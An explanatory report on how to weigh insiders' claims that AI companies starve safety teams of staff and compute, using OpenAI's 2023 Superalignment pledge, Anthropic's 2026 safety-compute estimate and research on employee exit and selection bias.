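# How to weigh insiders' claims that AI companies starve their safety teams of staff and compute

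## What insiders have alleged and why outsiders rely on them

In July 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a team to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised this work a fifth of the compute it had secured by then (compute is chip time for training, studying and running AI models). Ten months later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team then said that it had never received anything close to a fifth, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...*).

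The Superalignment team's case is the best-known example of a wider complaint. Critics say that frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) give too little to the people whose job is to prevent harm from those models. A resource claim is an allegation about how much staff, compute, money or time a company gives to safety work. Nearly all the evidence for resource claims comes from insiders, meaning current and former employees who describe what they saw at work. They know things that nobody else will disclose. But some of them have recently lost a job, an internal dispute or a lot of money, which could bias their accounts, and readers who cannot see the company's records have to decide how far to believe them.

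### What a safety team does and what it needs

A safety team tries to find out how an AI model could cause harm, and to prevent it. Some staff test new models for dangerous abilities before release, some build the filters and monitors that catch misuse afterwards, and others research problems that only stronger models will pose. The Superalignment team did this last kind of work, which OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes as an addition to the company's existing efforts to make current products safe.

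Companies train chatbots by having people rate a model's answers and pushing the model towards the answers they prefer. That works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and OpenAI expected that they could not do this for a system much smarter than themselves. So the team planned to have AI systems help people judge other AI systems, and to search models automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose (to pursue aims their makers do not want) and see whether its methods caught them. If this worked, the team would have an automated researcher about as able as a human one, and would then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work.

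Every item in that plan means running experiments on large models, which is why a safety team needs chips as well as people. A researcher with no compute has no way to test an idea, and chips are of little use until somebody thinks of a good experiment, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli borrows a simple model of this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to

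labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If a team keeps all its staff but gets a quarter of the compute it had planned on, its rate of progress falls to 0.25^0.45, or about 54 per cent, of the planned rate. That is a serious loss, but proportionally smaller than the cut in compute. The exponent of 0.45 is a guess about AI research in general, and safety work may depend on compute more or less than that.

Anthropic has argued that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute a company gives to safety does not measure its whole safety effort. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this caveat in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in making the argument, since it was publishing a small share of its own at the time. The argument is fair for a team that mostly reads transcripts or designs tests, but much weaker for a team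 whose stated plan was to run automated researchers at scale.

Monitoring uses compute differently, because it runs for as long as the models do. In August 2026 OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 per cent (Constantin, 2026). This figure is unrelated to the company's 2023 promise and is not evidence that OpenAI kept it.

### How a company divides its compute

A developer has a limited stock of chips, and several uses compete for it. The economist Li Gan sorts them into capability research (which makes models more powerful), safety research and service to customers. In the baseline of the model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 per cent. Those numbers follow from Gan's assumptions rather than real-world measurements,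 but they help explain why people argue about how compute is divided.

According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI divided its compute through a budget that it reassessed every quarter. A team with a new project between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond its allotment. The sources said that the Superalignment team's superiors routinely refused its requests, that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The sources also said that Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team with Jan Leike, was the only member with enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its share, and that the team lost this influence when it lost him. If they are right, the public promise was not enough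 to secure the compute, and someone had to argue for it successfully every quarter.

However, a safety team may be refused chips because managers think little of its work or because every research team is short of them, and the two look the same from inside the team. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that when the company's image generator went viral in March 2025, OpenAI did not have the chips to keep up and took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve customers. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present", in remarks that Gizmodo quoted. He was still predicting a shortage in 2026, when he told a conference audience that the world would not have enough compute to satisfy demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*.

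### Why nobody outside can look the figures up

AI companies presumably have records of how much compute each team received, since a company that budgets chips by the quarter must know this roughly. Outsiders can only estimate the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), for instance, explains how that research group estimates the compute that five large developers use for research and for running models, but such estimates cannot show which team got the chips. In December 2026, Ritchie's *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* was still asking the companies to publish even the amount of compute used to train each model.

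In September 2026 Anthropic conceded that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and released some measurements of its own, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The Superalignment dispute lacked a figure of this kind. But this one covers about a week at one company, and it is a share of research compute rather than of all compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can verify its safety practices and monitor figures like this one. Until they report, outsiders have to rely on the company's own estimate.

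AI companies have no technical need for this secrecy. Anthropic itself calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to disclose it. A company would log the chip-hours of every job, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, publish the split about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. The hard part is sorting the jobs, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition. They count a project as capability work if it makes models more capable at all, even when it also makes them safer. A company that counted such mixed projects as safety work could report a far larger safety share from the same logs.

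For now, the people who know how a company divides its chips among teams are its managers and whoever runs the chip clusters. Each team that asked for chips also knows its own share. When managers do not publish the split, outsiders depend on one of these people talking.

### The forms of insider evidence

Insiders talk in several ways, and how much they lose by talking varies a lot. Some of the entries below concern people who resigned or were dismissed.

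| Form | What it usually offers | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation statement | A named leaver's reasons, often in a few posts | The job; goodwill in a small industry; sometimes equity |
| Open letter | A general complaint or demand over many signatures | Less for each signer than speaking alone; most for those still employed |
| Anonymous testimony | Detail, by way of a journalist | Little while the anonymity holds; job and equity if it fails |
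| Leaked document | The company's own words or numbers | Dismissal, and perhaps a suit for breach of confidentiality |
| Lawsuit | Specific allegations against a named party | Legal fees, years of effort, hostile scrutiny of the plaintiff |
| Complaint to a regulator | Allegations with supporting papers, often out of public view | Retaliation, which the law may forbid without preventing it |
| Sworn testimony | Answers to a lawyer's questions under oath | Cross-examination, and prosecution for a deliberate lie |

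The people who spoke to Kahn withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (shares or share-like units they had already earned), or both. OpenAI's exit papers at the time contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred departing employees from criticising the company. Those who broke it risked losing their vested equity.

Few people give up money or a career for a story they do not believe, so an insider's sacrifice is evidence of sincerity. A sincere researcher can still be wrong about how much compute another team received. The insiders who risked the most also did not provide the most information. Leike put his name to his criticism but spent only about a sentence of it on compute. The anonymous sources risked less and supplied nearly everything else: the quarterly budget, the flex requests and the names of the executives.

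Unlike other insider accounts, sworn testimony can be compelled. In *Greg Brockman's Rough Day*, Drew recounts how a lawyer for Elon Musk relentlessly questioned Brockman in federal court in Oakland about his financial stake in OpenAI and in companies that do business with it. Few executives would volunteer answers on that subject. But the lawyers choose the questions, and a lawsuit over something else may never address how many chips a safety team had.

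Compilations of insider evidence can lead readers to count the same evidence twice. In 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a long collection that draws on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Much of the material had already appeared elsewhere, as Nolan (2025) noted in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. The collection is a useful index, but the articles it repeats are not additional evidence for a reader who has already counted them.

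### Resource claims and other claims

Insiders often complain about resources alongside many other things. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", the line Fortune (2024) led with. In the same series of posts, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The first claim is about culture, which no accounting records could settle, but OpenAI's allocation records would largely confirm or refute the claim about compute.

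Insiders also often make two other kinds of claim. Some question their leaders' honesty, which outsiders can sometimes check by comparing the leaders' statements with documents. Others warn of risks, including human extinction. These warnings are forecasts, and they rest at least partly on arguments that outsiders can examine.

Most resignation statements are of these other kinds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI around the same time as Leike, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle very powerful AI responsibly. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports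 that some important colleagues who had not left publicly agreed with him that the industry may be in a race towards catastrophe. Such agreement is unusual and deserves attention as evidence of what people at Anthropic believe about the danger, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's safety teams lack chips.

The same goes for anonymous testimony, even from many sources. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Axios story, based on more than two dozen sources, about employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who no longer thought their companies' strongest models safe to release. Axios had about four times as many sources as Kahn, but its story was on a different subject. Someone who has read a dozen such stories can easily believe that a dozen witnesses have described starved safety teams, when perhaps two of the stories mentioned staff or compute.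 Complaints about culture give a claim about resources some indirect support, since a company that cares little for safety work will probably fund it badly too. That support is weak, because a company can also fund a team generously and then ignore its advice.

### The order of the assessment

Weighing such a claim starts with what it means, because "a fifth of OpenAI's compute" can refer to several quite different amounts, and no witness can confirm a claim that nobody has defined. The next step is to consider who is speaking, since people who leave a company differ from people who stay, and contracts and equity keep some of those who leave quiet. A reader has to allow for both before drawing conclusions from how many insiders speak out.

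After that, the reader can test the evidence, using different tests for a single person's account, a letter from a group of employees, a leaked document and an unnamed source. The company's reply comes later, because a reader has to know exactly what the insiders alleged to tell whether the reply addresses it. Then it helps to look outside AI, at how often investigators in other fields have found whistleblowers to be right, and at NASA, Boeing and Facebook, where insiders made comparable allegations that others later investigated. The last step is to combine these findings into a probability that the claim, as worded, is true.

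## Establishing exactly what is being claimed

Suppose a researcher quits an AI company and writes that her safety team got 2 per cent of the compute, and the chief executive answers that the company gives 20 per cent to safety. Both may be telling the truth, because they are describing different quantities. The researcher is counting the compute for her team's experiments as a share of all the chips the company has today. The chief executive is counting the compute for every filter, test and monitor the company runs, as a share of the chips it had when he made a promise two years ago.

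### What a share leaves open

"Safety" is the hardest word in these claims to define. It can mean only research on future models, or it can also include the tests before a release and the classifiers (programs that screen what a chatbot reads and writes) that run continuously afterwards. Some projects make a model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw the line for a different purpose, a limit on the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They thought the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect classification, so they preferred to label some harmless work as capability work rather than let capability work pass as something else. Using their rule to calculate the share of resources spent on safety would therefore give a low figure. A company that writes its own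 definition for a press release has an incentive to count capability work as safety.

The total used to calculate a percentage matters nearly as much. "A fifth of our compute" may refer to every chip the company runs, those it uses for research, or those it had on some past date. If the company is buying chips quickly, the choice of date alone can change the percentage severalfold.

The period a claim covers also matters. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, his complaint covered "the past few months". Five of Kahn's sources agreed that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company then reinstated him. One source said instead that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could fit the same average for the team's ten months, so an average would not show which was right.

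The amounts of compute that a company promises a safety team, budgets for it and lets it use can also differ. Suppose a team has a quarterly budget of 10 units. It may use 6 because its experiments were not ready, or 13 because managers granted it extra chips after the budget was set. A manager who quotes the budget and a researcher who quotes the usage log will then give different numbers, though both are correct.

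Finally, an hour on one chip may do far more work than an hour on another, so the disclosure scheme that Dean and Larsen propose would record the type of chip used for every job and weight the hours accordingly. If a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each new chip does three times the work of an old one, a safety team with 20 of the old chips has 20 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power (20 out of 50 + 150). Whether the chips come in one block also matters, because a team cannot run one large experiment on many small allotments.

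### The arithmetic of OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI worded its July 2023 compute pledge in two ways in the same announcement. Near the top, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating a fifth of the compute it had secured "to this effort". Further down, it said that "over the next four years" it would put 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" into what it called superintelligence alignment, the new team's problem.

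"To date" limits the total to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. "Secured" might mean only the chips then running, or it might also include chips on order and capacity reserved under contract for later years, which would make the total larger. "Over the next four years" does not specify how much the company had to provide in any one year.

The team itself did not know how the promised compute would be spread over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave it clear metrics, and that the promise could have meant 20 per cent in each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. These are the full-rate, spread-out and back-loaded readings. To compare them, this report assumes that the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was 100 units a year and that its total capacity later grows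 to 300. The growth figure is illustrative, not an estimate of how fast OpenAI grew.

| Reading | Units owed per year | Share of a total of 100 | Share of a total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rate | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| Spread-out | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| Back-loaded, years one to three | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2% | 0.3 to 0.7% |
| Back-loaded, year four | 14 to 17 | 14 to 17% | 4.7 to 5.7% |

The full-rate reading comes to 80 units over the four years, and the other two come to 20 each. Two careful readers of the announcement can therefore disagree by a factor of four about how much OpenAI promised.

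The full-rate reading seems the most natural. Chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would keep working for years, so a fifth of them over four years means 20 units each year. To get 5 units a year, a reader has to treat the secured compute as a fixed quantity, equal to one year's work by those chips, and spread a fifth of it over four years. That reading is strained, though not absurd for a company that buys compute in fixed amounts under contract. Leike apparently expected a lot of compute. He wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quoted.

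Later reports put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. Whether that broke the pledge depends on how the pledge is read and how much OpenAI's compute had grown. If capacity was still 100 units, the team was getting 1 to 2 units, which breaks the pledge on the full-rate and spread-out readings but not on the back-loaded one. If capacity had reached 300, the team was getting 3 to 6 units, still far below the 20 that the full-rate reading requires. The spread-out reading requires 5 units, or about 1.7 per cent of 300, so a 2 per cent share would be enough but a 1 per cent share would not.

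By the same arithmetic, 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute would amount to 20 units only if the company's total were 1,000 units (20 ÷ 0.02), ten times what it had secured when it made the promise. The team existed for only ten months, so if the reported share is right, it almost certainly did not get what the full-rate reading promised. The spread-out reading would have required a total of only 250 to 500 units, which is much easier to believe.

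OpenAI has one more possible defense. It promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute, so other teams' work on the problem would count too. But with a total of 300, those other teams would have had to use 14 to 17 units to make up the 20, or between two and six times what the Superalignment team got. OpenAI had called that team its "chief basic research bet", so it would be odd to give it so much less than everyone else working on the same problem.

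On the back-loaded reading, OpenAI could not have broken its promise in 2023 or 2024, because the compute it owed was not due until the fourth year, from July 2026 to July 2027. That is more than two years after OpenAI dissolved the team. By then the compute owed might also be a small share of OpenAI's capacity. If capacity had grown tenfold (again only an illustration), even 17 units would be 1.7 per cent of it. Such a promise would have been of little use to the people who joined the team in 2023, and OpenAI could have ruled out this reading by giving them a schedule.

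This also limits what we can conclude from the statement by Kahn's sources that the team never got close to its fifth. They measured against the compute secured as of July 2023, which is the correct total, so if they are right, the team did not get the full-rate amount. But the statement would also be true if OpenAI had followed the spread-out reading exactly, because 5 units is not close to 20.

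### How the pledge changed in 2024

On 22 July 2024, two months after Kahn's article, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of "its computing resources to research on AI safety". They cited both OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article, but they left out "secured to date" and the four years, and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. This changed the commitment from a fifth of a fixed amount of compute to a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, but also made it easier to meet by counting a wider range of research.

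They also asked for the actual percentage, but only if the answer was no. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered yes on 31 July. He said the company had committed at least 20 per cent of the computing resources it had secured, over several years, and was upholding that commitment. He added that OpenAI had always meant it for safety work across the company rather than for a single team. He gave no figure for how much computing the company was using for safety.

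Altman repeated the point the next day in a post that NDTV carried. He wrote that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

| Who and when | Purpose | Total | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured to date | Next four years |
| Senators, July 2024 | Research on AI safety | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated |
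| Kwon, July 2024 | Safety work across the company | Computing resources OpenAI had secured | Several years |
| Altman, August 2024 | Safety work across the company | Computing resources | Not stated |

OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute when it made the announcement in July 2023, so Altman and Kwon have a case on the number of teams. They don't have one on the purpose, because the new team's work was meant to add to what OpenAI already did about current models, misuse, bias and other issues, and Altman's phrase includes all of that existing work. Under his wording, the company could meet the pledge at least partly with what it was already doing.

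Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and has 300 now. Superintelligence alignment gets 3 units, and tests, filters and monitors for current products get another 30. A critic could say that 1 per cent of the company's compute goes to the problem named in the pledge. Altman could say that safety gets 33 units, which is 33 per cent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and well above the 20 per cent he promised. Both statements would be accurate, but only the critic's is about the 2023 promise, because Altman's also counts work on current products.

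The wider wording could even cover work that began years later. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* concerns the separate figure from August 2026. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100 units of other work, it takes 20 out of 120, or 16.7 per cent of the total. If OpenAI had 300 units in total and monitored all its work this way, monitoring would use 50 of them, more than twice what the pledge requires as Altman restated it. Monitoring would contribute nothing to the 2023 pledge unless it also helped to solve superintelligence alignment.

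### Counting people

Headcounts raise the same problems as compute shares, although they look simpler. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that nearly half of the company's long-term safety staff had left within several months. He said the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16, which is a drop of about 47 per cent. OpenAI uses AGI to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

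Kokotajlo's percentage is a share of a group of 30 people, not of OpenAI's whole staff, and the group excluded those who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current products. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman named eight people who had recently left, including John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. Kokotajlo himself makes eleven. If all eleven belonged to the group, we have names for most of its 14 departures, which is good support for a claim of this kind.

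Kahn's reporting allows a rough check of the starting figure. About 25 people were still on the Superalignment team when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both leaders had left. If the company-wide total was 30, only a few of those people worked outside that team. So either Kokotajlo was using a strict definition, or OpenAI had very few people elsewhere who worked on long-term safety.

Kokotajlo quit in April 2024, before Leike, Schulman and others left, so his figure for August must have come at least partly from what other people told him or announced in public. He told Goldman that he still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI, so he was well placed to hear what was happening there.

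The figure also depends on what "left" means. A count of the Superalignment team's members would have fallen from about 25 to zero in a single day, even though OpenAI reassigned those people within the company. Kokotajlo said some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. His figure of 16 seems to be the number still there out of the original 30. If OpenAI had hired 10 new people for such work in the meantime (an invented figure), 26 people would have been doing it, and "nearly half have left" would still have been true. A company that wants a larger number can also count everyone whose job involves safety at all.

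Staff numbers also don't reflect how much each person contributes. The people who left included both heads of the Superalignment team, and losing a leader who could win compute for 25 others does more damage than one departure out of 30 suggests.

None of this shows that OpenAI cut the jobs. Kokotajlo described it as "people sort of individually giving up", which he connected with the company's shift towards products. If he is right, the safety effort lost staff because people no longer wanted to do the work there. That is serious, but it is different from OpenAI refusing to pay for safety staff. To show that OpenAI starved its safety teams of staff, a critic would need evidence that it closed posts, turned down requests to hire or left vacancies open.

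OpenAI did not reply to Goldman before publication. A day later, the company sent a statement saying that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. It did not dispute the figures of 30 and 16 or give its own. Silence on a figure is weak evidence that the figure is right, because companies often decline to discuss staff numbers even when a critic has them wrong.

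### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic answered several of these questions in its September 2026 estimate by stating both the total and the week. The figure also measures compute that Anthropic used rather than compute it promised.

Anthropic defined safety work narrowly. According to 凤凰网, it excluded any work that advances both safety and capabilities, as well as a separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers, so it called the 6 per cent a conservative estimate. Excluding mixed projects follows the same principle as Westover and Sheffield's rule, and a company that only wanted the largest possible number would have counted them. The narrow definition makes the figure more believable as a minimum, but it also means the figure does not cover everything Anthropic devotes to safety. For instance, a full account would have to include the compute behind the monitors that, according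 to the same release, checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's AI agents in August.

The percentage depends on the total it is measured against. Dean and Larsen illustrate their disclosure scheme with a hypothetical company that uses 66 per cent of its compute for capability research. If Anthropic resembled that company, its research as a whole would take about 70 of every 100 units of compute, and safety research would get 6 per cent of that, or 4.2 units. Suppose also that mixed projects took 7 units and the classifiers 3. Only the 6 per cent figure is Anthropic's, and the rest are illustrative.

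| Work counted as safety | Total used | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | Research compute (70) | 6% |
| Safety research only | All compute (100) | 4.2% |
| Safety research and mixed projects | Research compute (70) | 16% |
| Safety research, mixed projects and classifiers | All compute (100) | 14.2% |

An insider who wanted to embarrass this company could truthfully say 4 per cent, and its press office could truthfully say 16.

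At a company that trains large models, the share of compute that goes to safety research can change a lot from week to week. Suppose that safety research uses 6 of the 100 units of research compute in an ordinary week, and that a big training run then adds another 100 units. The safety share drops to 3 per cent, although safety researchers still have their 6 units. When the run ends, the share returns to 6 per cent. A reader would need figures for several months to know whether the week in July was typical.

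Anthropic also gave a second figure, about 12 per cent, but press accounts disagree about what it measured. 凤凰网 reported that it was safety's share of the compute when Anthropic counted only research carried out by AI systems. EconoTimes reported that it was AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which has nothing to do with safety. 凤凰网 is the more reliable source here because it published within a day of the release and detailed the exclusions, while EconoTimes ran a few short paragraphs five weeks later. An insider who half remembers a slide from an internal meeting could easily make the same mistake about what a figure measures.

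OpenAI's 20 per cent can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6 per cent, because it was a share of a fixed amount of compute from 2023. On the full-rate reading, if OpenAI's capacity were three times the old level, it would keep its pledge in full by giving the effort 6.7 per cent of its compute. That is close to Anthropic's figure, but the two still aren't comparable, because OpenAI's is a share of all compute and Anthropic's is a share of research compute. Anthropic itself described its measurements as prototypes and said that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent checks.

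### Questions to put to a number

These questions apply equally to a figure from a company and to one from its critics.

- Which work counts as safety, and who drew the line? Ask about mixed projects and classifiers by name, because they can more than double a share.
- What is it a share of, and as of what date? If the total is a past one, ask what the share would be today.
- Which weeks, months or years does it cover, and why those? A short period may have caught a large training run or a round of resignations.
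- Did the company promise this amount, budget it or use it? If it is a promise, ask how much falls due each year.
- Which chips were they, or which people? For staff, ask also whether the count includes new hires and people who moved to another team.
- How does the speaker know? A person may have read the figure in a log, heard it in a meeting or worked it out from a colleague's remark.
- What result would show the claim to be false, and when could anyone check? For OpenAI's pledge, the answer on the full-rate reading was the team's first quarterly budget. On the back-loaded reading it is July 2027.

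## Allowing for who leaves, who stays and who speaks

Most employees of an AI company never speak publicly about its budget. The few who do have usually left, decided to talk, and found a journalist or an audience interested in what they say. People with some opinions are more likely to get through each of these steps than others, so the people we hear from differ systematically from the people we don't, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

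### Leaving, speaking and getting reported

The standard account of what unhappy employees do comes from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. He argued that members of a declining organisation can either leave it ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"), and that loyalty keeps some of them from leaving. In a later essay, he explained that he had thought of exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless the person felt loyal, while voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. On that view, unhappy staff will leave more readily than they will speak up.

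People who leave a company are probably less happy with it than those who stay, so their accounts tend to be more critical. But people also leave for better pay, for their health, or because a partner has found work elsewhere. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* calls exit a "crude and sometimes uninterpretable message" about why people go. A safety researcher who leaves to found a start-up may have had all the compute she wanted.

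A company can also lose safety staff without anyone leaving. The newsletter Obsolete reported in 2025 that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down weeks earlier as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, and had become an intern on a healthcare team. His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had moved to other work at OpenAI, also without a public announcement. A count of resignations would have missed both changes and so erred in the company's favour.

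Leavers who speak out are also a selected group, but here the bias could go either way. People with a grievance have a reason to talk, while those who had enough compute rarely say so publicly when they leave. But people with a grievance also have more to fear from a former employer, and contracts keep some of them quiet.

What gets reported is biased against the company, since a safety team having enough compute is not much of a story. The nearest evidence comes from Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers. Sockin and Sojourner (2020), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, found that jobseekers rated reviews more helpful if they contained more negative information, whichever aspect of the job it concerned. Jobseekers may want bad news for the same reason newspaper readers do, which is that the employer already supplies the good news. Sockin and Sojourner also found that the text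 of job advertisements resembles positive reviews more closely than negative ones.

### One complaint among thirty leavers

Suppose a lab funds its safety work well and has 200 safety staff, 30 of whom leave in a year. Even so, each leaver has a 5 per cent chance of complaining publicly about resources, perhaps because of a quarrel with a manager or a project that lost out to a better one. The chance of at least one complaint is then 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 per cent. Among five such labs, at least one complaint a year is practically certain.

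Suppose a second lab of the same size does starve its safety staff, and each of its 30 leavers has a 20 per cent chance of complaining.

| Public complaints from 30 leavers | Well-funded lab | Starved lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.1% |
| Exactly one | 34% | 0.9% |
| At least one | 79% | 99.9% |
| Six or more | 0.3% | 57% |

If we know only that somebody complained, we learn very little, because that was likely at either lab. We learn a lot if we know that six or more of the 30 complained. If we know that exactly one did, the evidence favours the well-funded lab by more than thirty to one. A single complaint can therefore count slightly against a company or strongly in its favour, depending on whether we know how many other leavers kept quiet.

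These numbers depend heavily on the 20 per cent chance that someone leaving the starved lab complains. If fear or contracts reduced that chance to 5 per cent, the two columns would be identical and we could learn nothing from the count. The calculation also assumes that leavers decide independently. In practice they talk to each other and may follow an admired leader who quits. Complaints then come in clusters, so six complaints from six friends are weaker evidence than six independent ones.

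The rate of complaints is hard to work out in a real case such as the Superalignment team's. The team had about 25 members, and Kahn had about six sources. If all six were members, roughly a quarter of the team complained, which is far above 5 per cent. But Kahn described them only as familiar with the team, so some may have worked elsewhere. A reporter who rings round a team will also hear from people who would never have posted anything, so we can't compare that quarter directly with a rate of unprompted complaints. I would still put more weight on six people out of a group this small than on one angry post from a company of thousands.

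### Reviews and exit interviews

Glassdoor limits how many reviews people can read before writing one, which lets researchers compare volunteers with people who would otherwise have stayed silent. According to Sockin and Sojourner, Marinescu and colleagues found in 2018 that people who had hit the limit rated their employers lower on average than other reviewers did. That suggests that volunteers' reviews are too favorable overall, and that people with bad things to report tend not to volunteer them.

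Chamberlain's *Give to Get* (2017), a study for Glassdoor, points to a different bias. He compared more than 116,000 reviews, some by users who faced the limit and the rest by a statistically matched group who didn't. The limit reduced the share of one-star reviews by 3.6 percentage points and of five-star reviews by 2.1 points, while three-star and four-star reviews became more common. So volunteers had been too extreme in both directions. His figures imply that the limit raised the average rating by about 0.06 of a star, whereas Marinescu and colleagues found lower ratings among those who faced it. Applying a fixed discount to everyone who volunteers a complaint would therefore be a mistake.

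Critics also tend to leave out details that would make their claims more useful to others. Sockin and Sojourner found that reviewers were more likely to hide their job title or location when their review was negative, especially if they still worked for the company or if the company was small. A safety team of 25 people is also small, so a critic who gives her role and the date of a meeting has almost identified herself.

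What people tell an employer when they leave is even less reliable. Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, studied everyone who left regular jobs at a university in 1987. A supervisor had recorded a single reason for each departure on a form. Between 3 and 15 months later, Campion asked the leavers and their supervisors for all the important reasons. In 278 cases, everyone he asked replied.

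| Share of all reasons given | Official form | Supervisor, asked later | Leaver, asked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher wages or career opportunity | 30.7% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Dissatisfied with supervision | 0.4% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| Dissatisfied with working conditions | 0.4% | 4.1% | 7.6% |

Only one official form blamed the supervisor, while leavers did so about 44 times. Part of the gap arose because the form had room for only one reason and supervisors had to explain awkward choices in writing. But supervisors still hardly ever blamed themselves when Campion asked them again without those limits. He also left some sensitive cases, including some firings, out of the survey of leavers, so the true gap may be larger. An AI company's records that list better opportunities as the reason its safety researchers left are therefore weak evidence that they were content.

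People who leave also hold back when they speak for themselves. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, by König, Richter and Isak, describes a 1969 study in which Lefkowitz and Katz compared the reasons people gave in exit interviews with their answers to a later questionnaire. The two matched only weakly, and people seemed to have withheld their real opinions in the interview. It is therefore common for someone to write a warm farewell message and criticize the company harshly a year later. The later account is often franker, but it can also be more bitter, since a year gives people time to reinterpret what happened.

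König and colleagues also surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job. The 67 who had had an exit interview were less willing than the rest to complain about their former employer, apparently because they felt it had treated them fairly as they left. But employers were more likely to interview people who resigned graciously, who may complain less anyway. In either case, how strongly people complain depends partly on how they left, which is a separate matter from how much compute their team had.

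Exit interviews also leave out everyone who stayed, a weakness that *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* identified by following hospital nurses who stayed as well as those who resigned. If most leavers mention a shortage of compute, we don't know whether those who remain would say the same. If they would, the shortage doesn't explain well why some people left and others didn't, but the claim that there was a shortage becomes much stronger.

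### Why stayers sound content

The people who stayed are a selected group too, so asking them doesn't solve the problem. If 8 people on a safety team of 20 think they have too little compute, and 6 of them leave, only 2 of the remaining 14 think so. A manager who surveyed the team after the resignations would be reassured to see the share of unhappy staff fall from 40 to 14 per cent, even though the team's compute hadn't changed.

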